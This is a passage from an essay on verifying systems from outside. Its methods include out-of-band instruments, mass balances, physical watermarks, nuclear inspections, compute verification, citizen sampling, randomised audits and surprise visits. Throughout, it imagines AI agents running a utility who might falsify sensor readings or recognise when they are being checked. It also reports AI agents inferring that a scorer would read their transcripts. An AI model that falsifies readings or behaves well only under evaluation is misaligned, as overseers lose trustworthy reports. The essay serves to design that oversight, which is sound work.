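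The later attack changed the rotor speed. Paul Marks, in Communications of the ACM, writes that Stuxnet replayed recorded speeds as well as pressures. Langner disputes this common account. He found that the code suspended the normal control program, so any screen that displayed rotor speed would have kept the last value from before the attack. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so a frozen number looked right. But the sound in the hall changed as at least 164 centrifuges slowed almost to a stop and sped up again. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection.

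Broken centrifuges were also evidence of sabotage, though some break in normal operation. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimated that up to 10% failed each year. With about 4,000 centrifuges running, that is up to 400 a year without sabotage. The institute also reports a major problem in at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. Langner cautions that even the problems of 2009 could have had another cause.

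### Instruments with nothing to reprogram

An out-of-band instrument uses equipment and wiring separate from the system it checks. The simplest example is a dial pressure gauge, in which pressure straightens a curved metal tube and the tube turns a needle. The gauge has no network connection, software or power supply, so nobody can change its reading from a keyboard, but somebody has to walk over to read it.

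A hard-wired trip works even when nobody is monitoring the process. The example utility could put a paddle in the pipe that carries chlorine from the dosing pump. Moving liquid holds the paddle up, which keeps an electrical circuit closed, and the current holds open a spring-loaded valve on the works' outlet. When the pump stalls at 03:10, the paddle drops, the current stops and the spring shuts the valve. A cut wire or a dead battery also shuts the valve, so an intruder can't disable the trip by cutting off its power.

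A digital instrument can also be out-of-band. A chlorine meter with its own battery and memory qualifies, as long as nobody services it with a laptop that also connects to the controllers. Langner thinks contractors unknowingly carried Stuxnet into Natanz on their own laptops and memory sticks. Unlike a signature at the sensor, a separate meter also gives the auditor a second reading to compare with the first.

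Marks describes a more elaborate version proposed by three Iranian researchers. They added sensors to a propane compressor, trained a neural network on its normal behaviour and detected simulated intrusions early enough to shut the machine down. Engineers Marks interviewed were unconvinced, because every machine is slightly different and changes as it wears, so each would need its own model and regular retraining. One also asked how the plant would defend the new system from an intruder who had already compromised everything else. A paddle avoids these problems because its limit does not depend on a model. But it responds to only one thing, and another engineer pointed out that a pressure and a valve position can each be within limits while the combination slowly damages the machine.

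### What enters, what leaves and what stays

Separate instruments are more useful when physics links their readings. Water that enters a treatment works must either leave it or stay in its tanks, so the inflow should equal the outflow plus the gain in storage. Suppose that in one day the inflow meter records 100 units, the outflow meter records 93, and the tanks gain 2:

100 − 93 − 2 = 5 units missing

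Each measurement has an error. If the standard errors are 1 unit for the inflow, 0.93 for the outflow and 0.5 for storage, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the balance is:

√(1² + 0.93² + 0.5²) = 1.45

The missing 5 units are about 3.4 standard errors. Measurement error alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 1,700 days. A utility that investigated every gap above 3 standard errors would have about one false alarm a year.

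The calculation gives the size of the gap but not its cause, which could be a leak, a theft, a faulty meter or a false record. It also fails if the agents can edit any of the three numbers, because an agent could hide the missing water by entering an outflow of 98. The auditor therefore needs all three numbers from instruments the agents don't control, or an outflow figure from whoever receives the water.

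A loss of one unit can go unnoticed on any single day because it is only 0.7 standard errors. Over 30 days, the missing water adds up to 30 units, while the random errors of the flow meters partly cancel out. The error in storage does not grow, because storage depends only on the first and last tank levels. The standard error for the month is √(30 × 1² + 30 × 0.93² + 0.5²), or 7.5 units, so the loss is now 4 standard errors. But this works only for random errors. An inflow meter that always reads 1% too high also creates a gap of 30 units over the month, and averaging will not remove it.

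The utility could check its chlorine in the same way by putting the storage tank on a scale. Suppose the agents record that the works used 100 kilograms in a day, but the pump stalled for forty minutes, so the tank lost only 97.2 kilograms. If the recorded dose is accurate to 1 kilogram and the weight loss to 0.5, the gap is 2.5 standard errors, which is enough to justify asking the agents about it and checking the pump.

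### A random signal in the process

A replayed recording can pass a balance check, because all its readings were true when the sensors took them. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli published a way to detect replays. Their method adds a small random signal, now known as a physical watermark, to the commands that control a process, and tests whether the sensor readings respond to it. A recording contains the response to an old signal, so it won't match the current signal.

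*An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) writes the process as:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Bφₖ + wₖ

Here xₖ is the state of the process at step k, φₖ is the random signal, and wₖ is the natural disturbance. A describes how the process changes by itself, and B describes how it responds to the signal. At each step, a statistical test compares the sensor readings with those expected from a live feed and those expected from a replayed one.

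At the utility, a separate device could slightly raise or lower the dosing rate at random every minute. Suppose this shifts the chlorine level at the probe by 0.01 milligrams per litre, while other causes make the readings vary by 0.05 from minute to minute. The auditor takes each reading's difference from the average, reverses its sign if the device lowered the dose, and adds up the results. After n live readings, the expected total is 0.01n with a standard error of 0.05√n, or 0.2√n standard errors above zero. If the readings come from a recording, the expected total is zero.

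After 400 readings, or nearly seven hours, a live probe should score about 4 standard errors. If the auditor sets the threshold at 2, she will mistake about 2% of live probes for recordings and about 2% of recordings for live probes. For the same confidence in forty minutes, the device would have to move the chlorine level about three times as far. A stronger signal is easier to detect but makes the process harder to control, and *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem.

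A broken sensor can look like an attack. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) compares two tests during a simulated sensor fault, with results averaged over 500 trials. A chi-squared test, which checks whether the readings fit the expected behaviour of the process, raised an alarm. A correlation test, which checks only for the watermark, did not, because the faulty sensor was still responding to it. An operator who runs both tests can therefore tell some faults from replays.

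The method also depends on keeping the signal secret. Stuxnet's code sat between the control program and both the sensors and the valves. Code in that position could read the watermark from the commands, calculate the right response and add it to the false readings. The utility's device would therefore need its own wire to the pump, and the agents must not have access to the random numbers.

### Drift, calibration and false alarms

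All these checks compare instruments with one another or with a prediction, but instruments drift. Dirt collects on a chlorine probe, and the moving parts of a flow meter wear down. Two probes that agreed in January may disagree in March without any tampering, and staff who get a false alarm every week will soon ignore all alarms.

A technician can measure the drift by testing each probe in a solution of known strength. She records the reading before adjusting the probe, since the adjustment erases the evidence of drift. If each probe drifts by up to 0.02 milligrams per litre between visits, the utility can set its alarm for a difference of more than 0.04 in the daily averages. This tolerance also lets an agent falsify readings by a similar amount without triggering the alarm, and more frequent calibration reduces that amount.

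Drift and tampering usually follow different patterns. A dirty probe gets gradually less accurate until someone cleans it, so drift doesn't explain a disagreement between instruments that begins when a dosing pump stalls and ends when it restarts.

The technician should calibrate the independent meter with a reference solution she buys herself. She must not adjust the meter to match the control system, because the two would then agree even if an agent had falsified the control system's reading. She should keep the results on paper or in a file that the agents can't edit.

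A faulty trip can do harm, because a paddle stuck in the down position will cut off a town's water. Engineers often install three switches and act only when at least two agree. Suppose each switch has a 2% chance of being stuck on "stop" and a 2% chance of being stuck on "run". With a single switch, the works has a 2% chance of a needless shutdown and a 2% chance of missing a real stall. With three, each chance falls to about 0.12%, as long as the switches don't share a fault.

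### Choosing what to protect

Most equipment does not need three switches and a separate cable, which would be expensive to install for every pump and valve. If a problem takes days to cause harm, the utility can use a battery-powered meter with its own memory, which needs no long cable, and send a technician to read it once a week. The utility needs a hard-wired trip only where serious harm could occur before a person could act.

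Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, has developed a method for making this choice. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1 4 Reference Document* (2023) calls it consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. It starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined adversary will get into the network. Managers and engineers then work through four steps, which Idaho National Laboratory outlined in an earlier report:

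1. They decide which events would do the most serious harm.
2. They identify the devices that make those events possible.
3. They work out how an attacker could plausibly reach and misuse those devices.
4. They add protections to block the attack, and tripwires to reveal it.

For the example utility, the worst events might be untreated water reaching a hospital or a chlorine overdose. The list would then include the dosing pumps, outlet valves and outlet probe, but not the billing computers. The laboratory's starting assumption fits the agents well because they already have legitimate access to the network.

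The method sometimes leads a company to leave out a connection. In an example from Idaho National Laboratory, a water utility considers a cloud service that could start and stop the pumps at a remote station, which would save a lot of labour. But the design team realises that an intruder in the cloud service could control the pumps, so the utility postpones the purchase until it can bring the risk close to zero.

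The US government has also taken an interest in older equipment. In December 2015, a cyberattack cut off electricity to more than 225,000 people in Ukraine. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources wrote in *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), its report on a bill to protect the US grid, that the attack could well have been worse and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. The bill authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot programme.

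Congress put the programme into a defence act in December 2019. The text, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, requires national laboratories and volunteer companies to evaluate ways of isolating control systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems" and physical controls. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists the results: a national engineering strategy, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, reference designs and 20 categories of vulnerability. The list includes no trial of analog or manual backups, and in December 2025 the department still described the final report as "coming soon". The programme shows official interest in analog backups but offers no public evidence about how well they work or what they cost.

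### Nuclear inspectors and North Korea

Nuclear inspectors have to check a plant whose operator employs the staff, runs the equipment and keeps the records. The IAEA starts with a material balance like the one for water. Inspectors add the material that arrived to the opening stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with a physical count. As with water, measurement error limits what the balance can detect. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

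Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and equipment, and install their own cameras and radiation detectors. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, although it can't keep the container shut. If a sealed store has not changed since the last visit, the inspectors don't have to measure its contents again. They also take samples for analysis in laboratories that the operator does not control.

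In 1992, inspectors used samples to show that North Korea had made a false declaration to the IAEA. North Korea had said that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single experiment in 1990. The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the plant to collect dust.

The laboratories could date the plutonium from its radioactive decay. One form of it, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium that has already formed, which resets the clock. After t years, the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241 is approximately:

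e^(0.0485t) − 1

That gives about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. The samples had several different ages, so North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once. The waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had shown the inspectors, which suggested there was more plutonium somewhere.

Analysis of a few specks of dust had proved the declaration false, but it could not establish how much more plutonium there was. Inspectors needed access to measure it, so the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding waste, partly because of US satellite photographs. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

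### Checking AI computing from outside

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would use similar methods to verify international agreements on AI. An agreement might limit how much computing power a country or company can use to train a model. Inspectors would then have to check declared sites and search for undeclared ones.

Instruments at a declared site can measure its electricity use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power draw may help show whether chips are developing a model or serving users. Comparing the site's total draw with what its declared chips use also gives a rough check for undeclared chips. If a site draws 10 megawatts (MW) and its declared chips account for 8, the other 2 MW could run about 2,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The paper also borrows the IAEA's practice of comparing a building with its plans, which could reveal a hidden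 room full of chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight sets of proposals and conclude that undeclared sites are the hardest part. Inspectors at a known site can, as a last resort, have the power switched off and confirm that it stays off. An undeclared site has to be found first, and smaller ones are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings:

| Size in H100 equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from above |
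|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The 10 MW figure is based largely on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis of public images and that intelligence agencies may do better.

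Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do the same, and the United States alone has at least 137 large crypto-mining sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, argues that countries can share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. It proposes using satellites and power records to find suspicious buildings, then sending inspectors inside, where a data centre is immediately recognisable.

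All this is harder if the owner hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Many of the rest probably belong to companies that investigators could identify, but around a million are still unaccounted for.

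A hidden site might not use the public grid. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues for five years, a site would need only about 12 MW to do the same work, which is close to the smallest size that Clymer's classifier reliably found.

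## Outside laboratories and citizen measurement

The example utility owns its independent meters, so it still decides where to put them, who reads them and whether anyone outside learns the results. A university laboratory or a group of residents can measure without its permission. Outsiders have done this when official figures looked wrong, and sometimes when few existed.

### Lead in Flint's tap water

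In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began drawing its own from the Flint River. The river water was corrosive, and the city added nothing to stop it from dissolving lead in old pipes. The change affected about 99,000 residents, according to *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years*, an analysis by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

US rules require cities to test the homes most likely to have lead plumbing, and to act if more than 10% of the samples contain over 15 parts per billion (ppb) of lead. Flint passed in 2014, and passed again in 2015 only because the state's environment department had told it to leave out two high samples. The city had also asked residents to run their taps for five minutes the night before sampling, which can wash out lead before the sample is taken. Even if the laboratory measured every sample correctly,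 its results could have understated the lead in people's drinking water.

In April 2015 Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, taught a resident, LeeAnne Walters, over the phone how to take proper water samples. She sent him 30, which ranged from 300 ppb to more than 13,000, according to Virginia Tech Magazine's *They did nothing to deserve this*. One house may have unusual pipes, so Edwards's group prepared 300 sampling kits, and local organisations handed them out across the city. The instructions called for water that had stood in the pipes for at least six hours. Residents filled a one-litre bottle at normal flow, took more samples after 45 seconds and two minutes, and posted the kit to Virginia Tech.

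The group decided in advance what would count as a serious problem. Under the usual standard, no more than 10% of the highest-risk homes should exceed 15 ppb of lead. The group couldn't pick out the riskiest homes without records of which had lead pipes, so it lowered the threshold to 5 ppb. Flint Water Study's *Lead testing results for water sampled by residents* (2015) gives the results for the first 252 of 300 kits. Of the first-litre samples, 40.1% were over 5 ppb and 16.7% were over 15, so the homes failed both standards. Even if the 48 kits that had not come back had all contained no lead, 34% of the 300 would have been over 5 ppb and 14% over 15.

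Doctors at a Flint hospital found separate evidence in blood tests. *Elevated blood lead levels in children* (Hanna-Attisha, LaChance and colleagues, 2016) compared results for children under five from 2013, before the switch, and 2015, after it. The share with elevated lead rose from 2.4% to 4.9% in the city but did not change significantly outside it, which makes a regional cause such as dusty weather less likely.

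Researchers still disagree about how much harm the water did. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* reports that the share of Flint's young children with elevated blood lead fell from 5.42% in 2011 to 1.85% in 2019, with a temporary rise in June to August 2014. Hanna-Attisha, Lanphear and Landrigan (2018), in *Lead Poisoning in the 21st Century*, reject the view that the increase was too small to justify an emergency. Neither position supports the state's claim in 2015 that Flint's water was normal.

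The state resisted the outside evidence. Its own task force found in its *Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016) that the environment department had "stubbornly worked to discredit and dismiss" people who raised the alarm. The governor's office did not change course until October 2015, partly because the department kept assuring it that the water was safe. Flint returned to Lake Huron water on 16 October, about eighteen months after the switch and six weeks after Virginia Tech published its results. Virginia Tech's continued sampling also tested the repair. *Tracking reduction of water lead levels in two homes* reports that the 90th-percentile lead level in its samples fell from 26.8 ppb in August 2015 to 7.9 ppb two years later.

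### Diesel cars that recognised the test

Flint's pipes could not tell when someone was sampling. Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an official emissions test, and they ran cleaner during it.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know how European diesel cars performed on American roads. It gave a team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to find out, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). In the official test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The team instead put a portable analyser in each of three cars and drove them through Californian cities, along highways and up a mountain. It took one of them on a further trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles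 in the United States*, report these emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases:

| Car | Laboratory test | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The team had already checked the cars' computers for fault codes and found none. A cold engine could not explain the gap either, because only the laboratory test began with one, and cold starts usually raise emissions. To check the portable analyser, the team ran it beside the laboratory's equipment while testing car B. On the long trip, car B stayed below the limit when it cruised at a steady speed on flat road.

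Thompson and colleagues named no manufacturer and limited their conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two with the highest emissions as Volkswagens. California's air regulator then ran more tests. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but their emissions stayed high. The company admitted what it had done only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation in September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report. The cars' software had used steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time to detect when the car was being tested.

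The outsiders found the discrepancy, but it took a regulator with power over sales to get an explanation. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university team, credits California's regulator with having "carried the torch" after the ICCT and the university did their part.

Any visible difference between a test and ordinary use can reveal the test to the software being checked. The software does not have to be sure, because it can run clean whenever it suspects a test and cheat the rest of the time. A tester should therefore make the check look so much like ordinary operation that software trying to avoid detection would have to behave well nearly all the time. Turning the steering wheel while the car was on laboratory rollers would have removed one clue but left others, whereas driving on a public road removed most of them at once. AI models can also recognise evaluations. In July 2026,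 OpenAI's agents worked out from a benchmark's published paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts.

At the example utility, the agents might recognise that they are being checked when someone books a visit, requests unusual records or shows a technician's badge at the gate. A customer who fills a glass at her kitchen tap gives them no such warning. If the utility tests the agents with a false alarm, it should send the alarm through the usual channel at an ordinary hour and leave out the details that real alarms usually lack.

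One discovery does not show how common the problem is. ICCT (2014) therefore pooled road tests of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and more than 6,400 kilometres. ICCT (2020) argued for collecting more data from traffic, partly because other cheating software could still be undiscovered.

### Mapping radiation after Fukushima

When the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant failed in March 2011, the earthquake and tsunami had already disabled nearly all the prefecture's fixed radiation monitors. The government first evacuated a circle around the plant. But wind and rain had carried much of the contamination north-west, and some people fled from cleaner places to more contaminated ones. Officials soon measured radiation from cars and aircraft, but families could learn little about their own streets from a figure for a whole district.

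Safecast, a volunteer group that formed shortly after the Fukushima accident, found that shops had sold out of Geiger counters, so it built its own device. The device held a radiation sensor, a GPS receiver and a memory card in a case that volunteers could strap to a car window, and it saved a reading and its location every five seconds. Volunteers uploaded the files, and Safecast published them for anyone to use. Safecast's map eventually held well over 100 million readings.

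Radioactive decay is random, so a reading becomes more precise as the sensor registers more counts. Safecast's usual sensor gives about 334 counts a minute for each microsievert per hour, the unit on the map. At an ordinary background level of 0.1, it registers about 33 counts in a minute, with a standard error of √33, or about 6 counts (17%). Counting for five seconds would give about 3 counts and an error of around 60%, so the device reports a running total for the last minute. A car at 40 kilometres an hour covers 670 metres in that time, which blurs small hot spots, so a volunteer who wants to check a playground has to get out and hold the sensor still.

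Researchers later compared Safecast's readings with a survey that US government aircraft had flown soon after the accident. The two sets of readings were highly correlated, although the aircraft's were generally higher. The dates differed, and contamination decays and washes away, so some difference was likely even if all the instruments worked well. The comparison is stronger evidence for the relative contamination levels on the volunteers' map than for the accuracy of any single reading.

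The government made its main correction on 22 April 2011, about six weeks after the accident, when it extended the evacuation to the north-west. Safecast's volunteers were only starting to drive their routes then, so they can't take much credit for it. They added detail and a record that stayed in public hands.

### Who pays the outside auditor

An outside laboratory is less independent if the company under inspection can choose it, pay it and drop it. This was a problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hires an outside firm, which visits three times a year to measure water and air pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. Proper measurements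 at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
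2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, in which they measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again at the same place, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

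The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges measured pollution at a sample of these plants too, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported nearly 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only about 56% of the colleges' readings were, so the auditors had falsely cleared about 29%. The cheating was clearest for particles in boiler smoke. Auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there and 59% above the limit.

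The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so replacing bad firms with good ones cannot explain the result. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system still put 39% of the smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

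About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all the improvement was in water pollution; the change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because Gujarat saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the average effect comes from a few control plants with very high pollution. When the researchers cap the most extreme readings, the effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

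Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part contributed, because they introduced the first three together. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. They warn that the colleges might start to collude with auditors if the system ran longer. They tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner water and air at $7,300.

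A single back-check rarely proves that an auditor lied, because pollution changes from day to day. Suppose two honest readings taken ten days apart differ at random by about one standard deviation. An auditor who reports 0.3 standard deviations too low, the average bias under the old system, would not stand out after one comparison. After 44 independent comparisons, the standard error of the average difference is 1/√44, or about 0.15, so a bias of 0.3 is two standard errors from zero. The regulator should therefore judge auditors on many back-checks together.

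The example utility could easily recreate Gujarat's old system. If its agents handle purchasing, they can compare laboratories' past results and give the next contract to one that tends to find less contamination. That choice would bias the results even if every laboratory were honest. A regulator should assign the laboratory, pay it from a fee charged to all water companies, and send some samples to another laboratory.

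### When automation makes the figures more honest

Gujarat's false readings came from people, and taking people out of the reporting chain can help. In China, city officials once had considerable control over the air pollution figures that their superiors used to judge them. The central government then introduced monitors that sent readings automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the different dates on which cities made the change. Real pollution is unlikely to jump on the day a city automates its monitor, so a sudden rise in the reported figure suggests that earlier reports were too low.

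Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35% immediately after monitoring was automated and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, the old ones had shown about 74% of the true level (1/1.35). In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, which suggests that the false figures had kept people from protecting themselves.

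The monitors made the figures more accurate by reducing the control of officials who benefited from low readings. Officials still had some control, and in Xi'an they blocked a sampler with cotton. Officials may also regain some control through contracts. ABFER's *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a set of slides on newer research in China, describes evidence that reform led to new collusive ties through procurement, followed by under-reporting.

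If the example utility judges its AI agents by chlorine readings and also lets them control the probe, it brings back the conflict of interest that China's monitors reduced, because the agents could improve their scores by altering the readings. A simple instrument that isn't scored on its readings and sends them straight to the regulator would be closer to the Chinese reform than an AI system that collects, cleans and reports them.

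### Can volunteers' data be trusted?

Cheap instruments can be wrong without their owners noticing. A volunteer can measure the error by co-location, which means putting her device beside a reference instrument that a laboratory has calibrated and comparing the readings over time. Suppose a home chlorine meter reads 0.06 milligrams per litre too high on average over 30 paired readings, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the average is 0.05/√30, or about 0.01, so the volunteer can subtract 0.06 from her readings with some confidence. A single corrected reading will still be off by about 0.05 in either direction. The average of 25 such meters would be off by only about 0.01 if their errors were independent, but not if cold weather made them all err in the same direction.

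Co-location has to cover the conditions in which people will use the device, including the range of chlorine levels and temperatures. The reference also has to be trustworthy, so it can't be the utility's own probe.

Two parties can split one sample between two bottles and send them to different laboratories. If the results disagree by more than normal measurement error, at least one laboratory or bottle has a problem. If both laboratories find the same high level, the company can't easily blame the analysis. But anything that went wrong at the tap affects both bottles, so matching results don't show that the person collected the sample properly. Lead stays in the water on its way to a distant laboratory, but chlorine can fade within minutes, so someone has to measure it on the spot.

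Volunteers also choose themselves, which can bias the results. Suppose 5% of homes in a town have bad water and their owners are four times as likely as others to ask for a kit. About 17% of the kits will then come from homes with bad water (0.20/1.15), more than three times the true share. Flint's survey could have had this bias. But the official test was supposed to target the riskiest homes, so its results should not have been lower than the survey's, even if the survey included too many homes with bad water. The hospital's blood results did not depend on who asked for a kit.

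People can also keep the worst places out of a survey. *Testing Homes for Potential Sources of Lead Exposure* (Sefchick, Dusevic and colleagues, 2021) describes how high-school students in Pelham, New York, tested 80 houses for lead. Only 4 of 118 tap-water samples were over 15 ppb, but 9 of 48 paint samples contained lead-based paint. Old paint may have been the greatest danger to children, but residents were least willing to let the students test it. Choosing addresses at random reduces self-selection, provided the organisers also publish how many people refused. Safecast could not do this for its roads, so an empty patch on its map may only mean that nobody drove there.

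Volunteers who already believe that a company is poisoning them may keep sampling until they get a bad result, or even contaminate a bottle. Virginia Tech protected its survey against the first problem by choosing its threshold in advance and reporting low results as well as high ones. It also screened the 277 kits it received and accepted 269. Taking several samples from the same tap makes crude forgery harder, because someone who adds lead to one bottle must also produce believable levels in the others.

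A published protocol lets a sceptic repeat the work. For the example utility's customers, it should specify which tap to use, how long to run it, when to read the test strip and which readings the organisers will reject. The organisers could also mail volunteers a few sealed bottles of known chlorine strength to open and test straight away. A volunteer who cannot measure those bottles correctly needs a new strip or more practice before anyone relies on her readings.

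## Unannounced visits and mystery shoppers

Someone has to visit or call unannounced to find out whether anyone is on duty at a water treatment works, whether the outlet probe is still where the engineers put it, and what the utility does when someone reports a strange smell. A customer can measure the chlorine at her tap with a test strip, but she can't learn any of this from the result.

### How to make an unannounced visit

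Suppose the example utility has 12 treatment works and wants inspectors to visit each about once a month. A visit could go like this:

1. Someone outside the operation draws the works and the hour at random, including nights and weekends, and tells the inspectors as late as possible. The agents have no part in the draw, the travel bookings or the gate passes.
2. The inspectors take a short list of things they can see, count or measure. Is the outlet probe at its painted mark? Is the seal on the independent meter unbroken? How many chlorine drums are in the store? What does a handheld meter read at the outlet? "Is the site well run?" does not belong on the list, because two honest people could disagree about it.
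3. Two inspectors go, and each fills in the list alone before they compare answers. If each independently gets 5% of the yes-or-no answers wrong, they will disagree on 9.5% of them and can look again while they are still there. They will both be wrong on only 0.25%.
4. They finish their notes before they speak to the manager or put a question to an agent. Any explanation they hear later goes in a separate column, with the name of the person who gave it.

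Staff or agents at the first works can warn the others, so visits on the same day should start at the same time.

The separate column matters because an absent worker with a good excuse might otherwise be counted as present. In 2002 and 2003, researchers surveyed government health facilities in Udaipur, a district in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Banerjee and Duflo report that a local person visited 143 facilities every week on random days, while a separate monitor made monthly visits, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. The smallest facilities, usually run by one nurse, should have been open six days a week. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports that visitors found them closed 56% of the time. The nurse was on duty nearby in only 12% of those cases, so the natural excuse, that she was out seeing patients, could explain few of the closures.

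Each facility received 49 visits on average. If the visits were independent, the standard error for a facility closed 56% of the time would be about 7 percentage points, precise enough to identify the worst facilities. A single visit to each of 100 facilities would estimate the overall rate with an error of about 5 points, but would give almost no information about any individual facility.

### Absent teachers and nurses

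A head teacher who keeps the attendance register may be covering for her staff or herself. *Missing in Action*, published in 2006 by Nazmul Chaudhury and colleagues, reports a survey that did not rely on registers. Enumerators made surprise visits to primary schools and health clinics in Bangladesh, Ecuador, India, Indonesia, Peru and Uganda, and recorded which staff they could find. Averaged across the countries, about 19% of teachers and 35% of health workers were absent. Some had good reasons, so these figures do not measure misconduct.

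Visits like these can also test whether another form of monitoring works. Seva Mandir, a charity in Udaipur, ran small schools with one teacher each, and many teachers were often absent. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) report an experiment in which teachers at randomly chosen schools received a camera that stamped each picture with a date and time they could not alter. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the teacher's pay depended on the attendance shown in the pictures. J-PAL's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India* reports a sample of 113 schools.

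The comparison schools had no cameras, so the researchers measured the scheme's effect on absence by making unannounced visits to both groups of schools. *Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna, 2005), an earlier version of the study, reports that 42% of teachers were absent in the comparison schools and 22% in the schools with cameras. Teachers who were present were about as likely to be teaching in either group, so they had not come in just for the photograph. Test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations.

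Seva Mandir then tried something similar with government nurses. Each nurse in the scheme had to stamp a register on the clinic wall three times a day, using a password-protected machine that printed the date and time. The charity monitored 33 randomly chosen clinics with one nurse on Mondays, when every nurse had to be at her clinic. Another 39 clinics served as controls. A nurse who missed more than half the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence. If she did so in a second month, she would be suspended.

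Seva Mandir collected the registers, but the local health administration paid the nurses and decided which absences to excuse. From May to October 2006, unannounced visitors found 59% of monitored nurses at work on Mondays, compared with 30% of unmonitored nurses. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43% in both groups.

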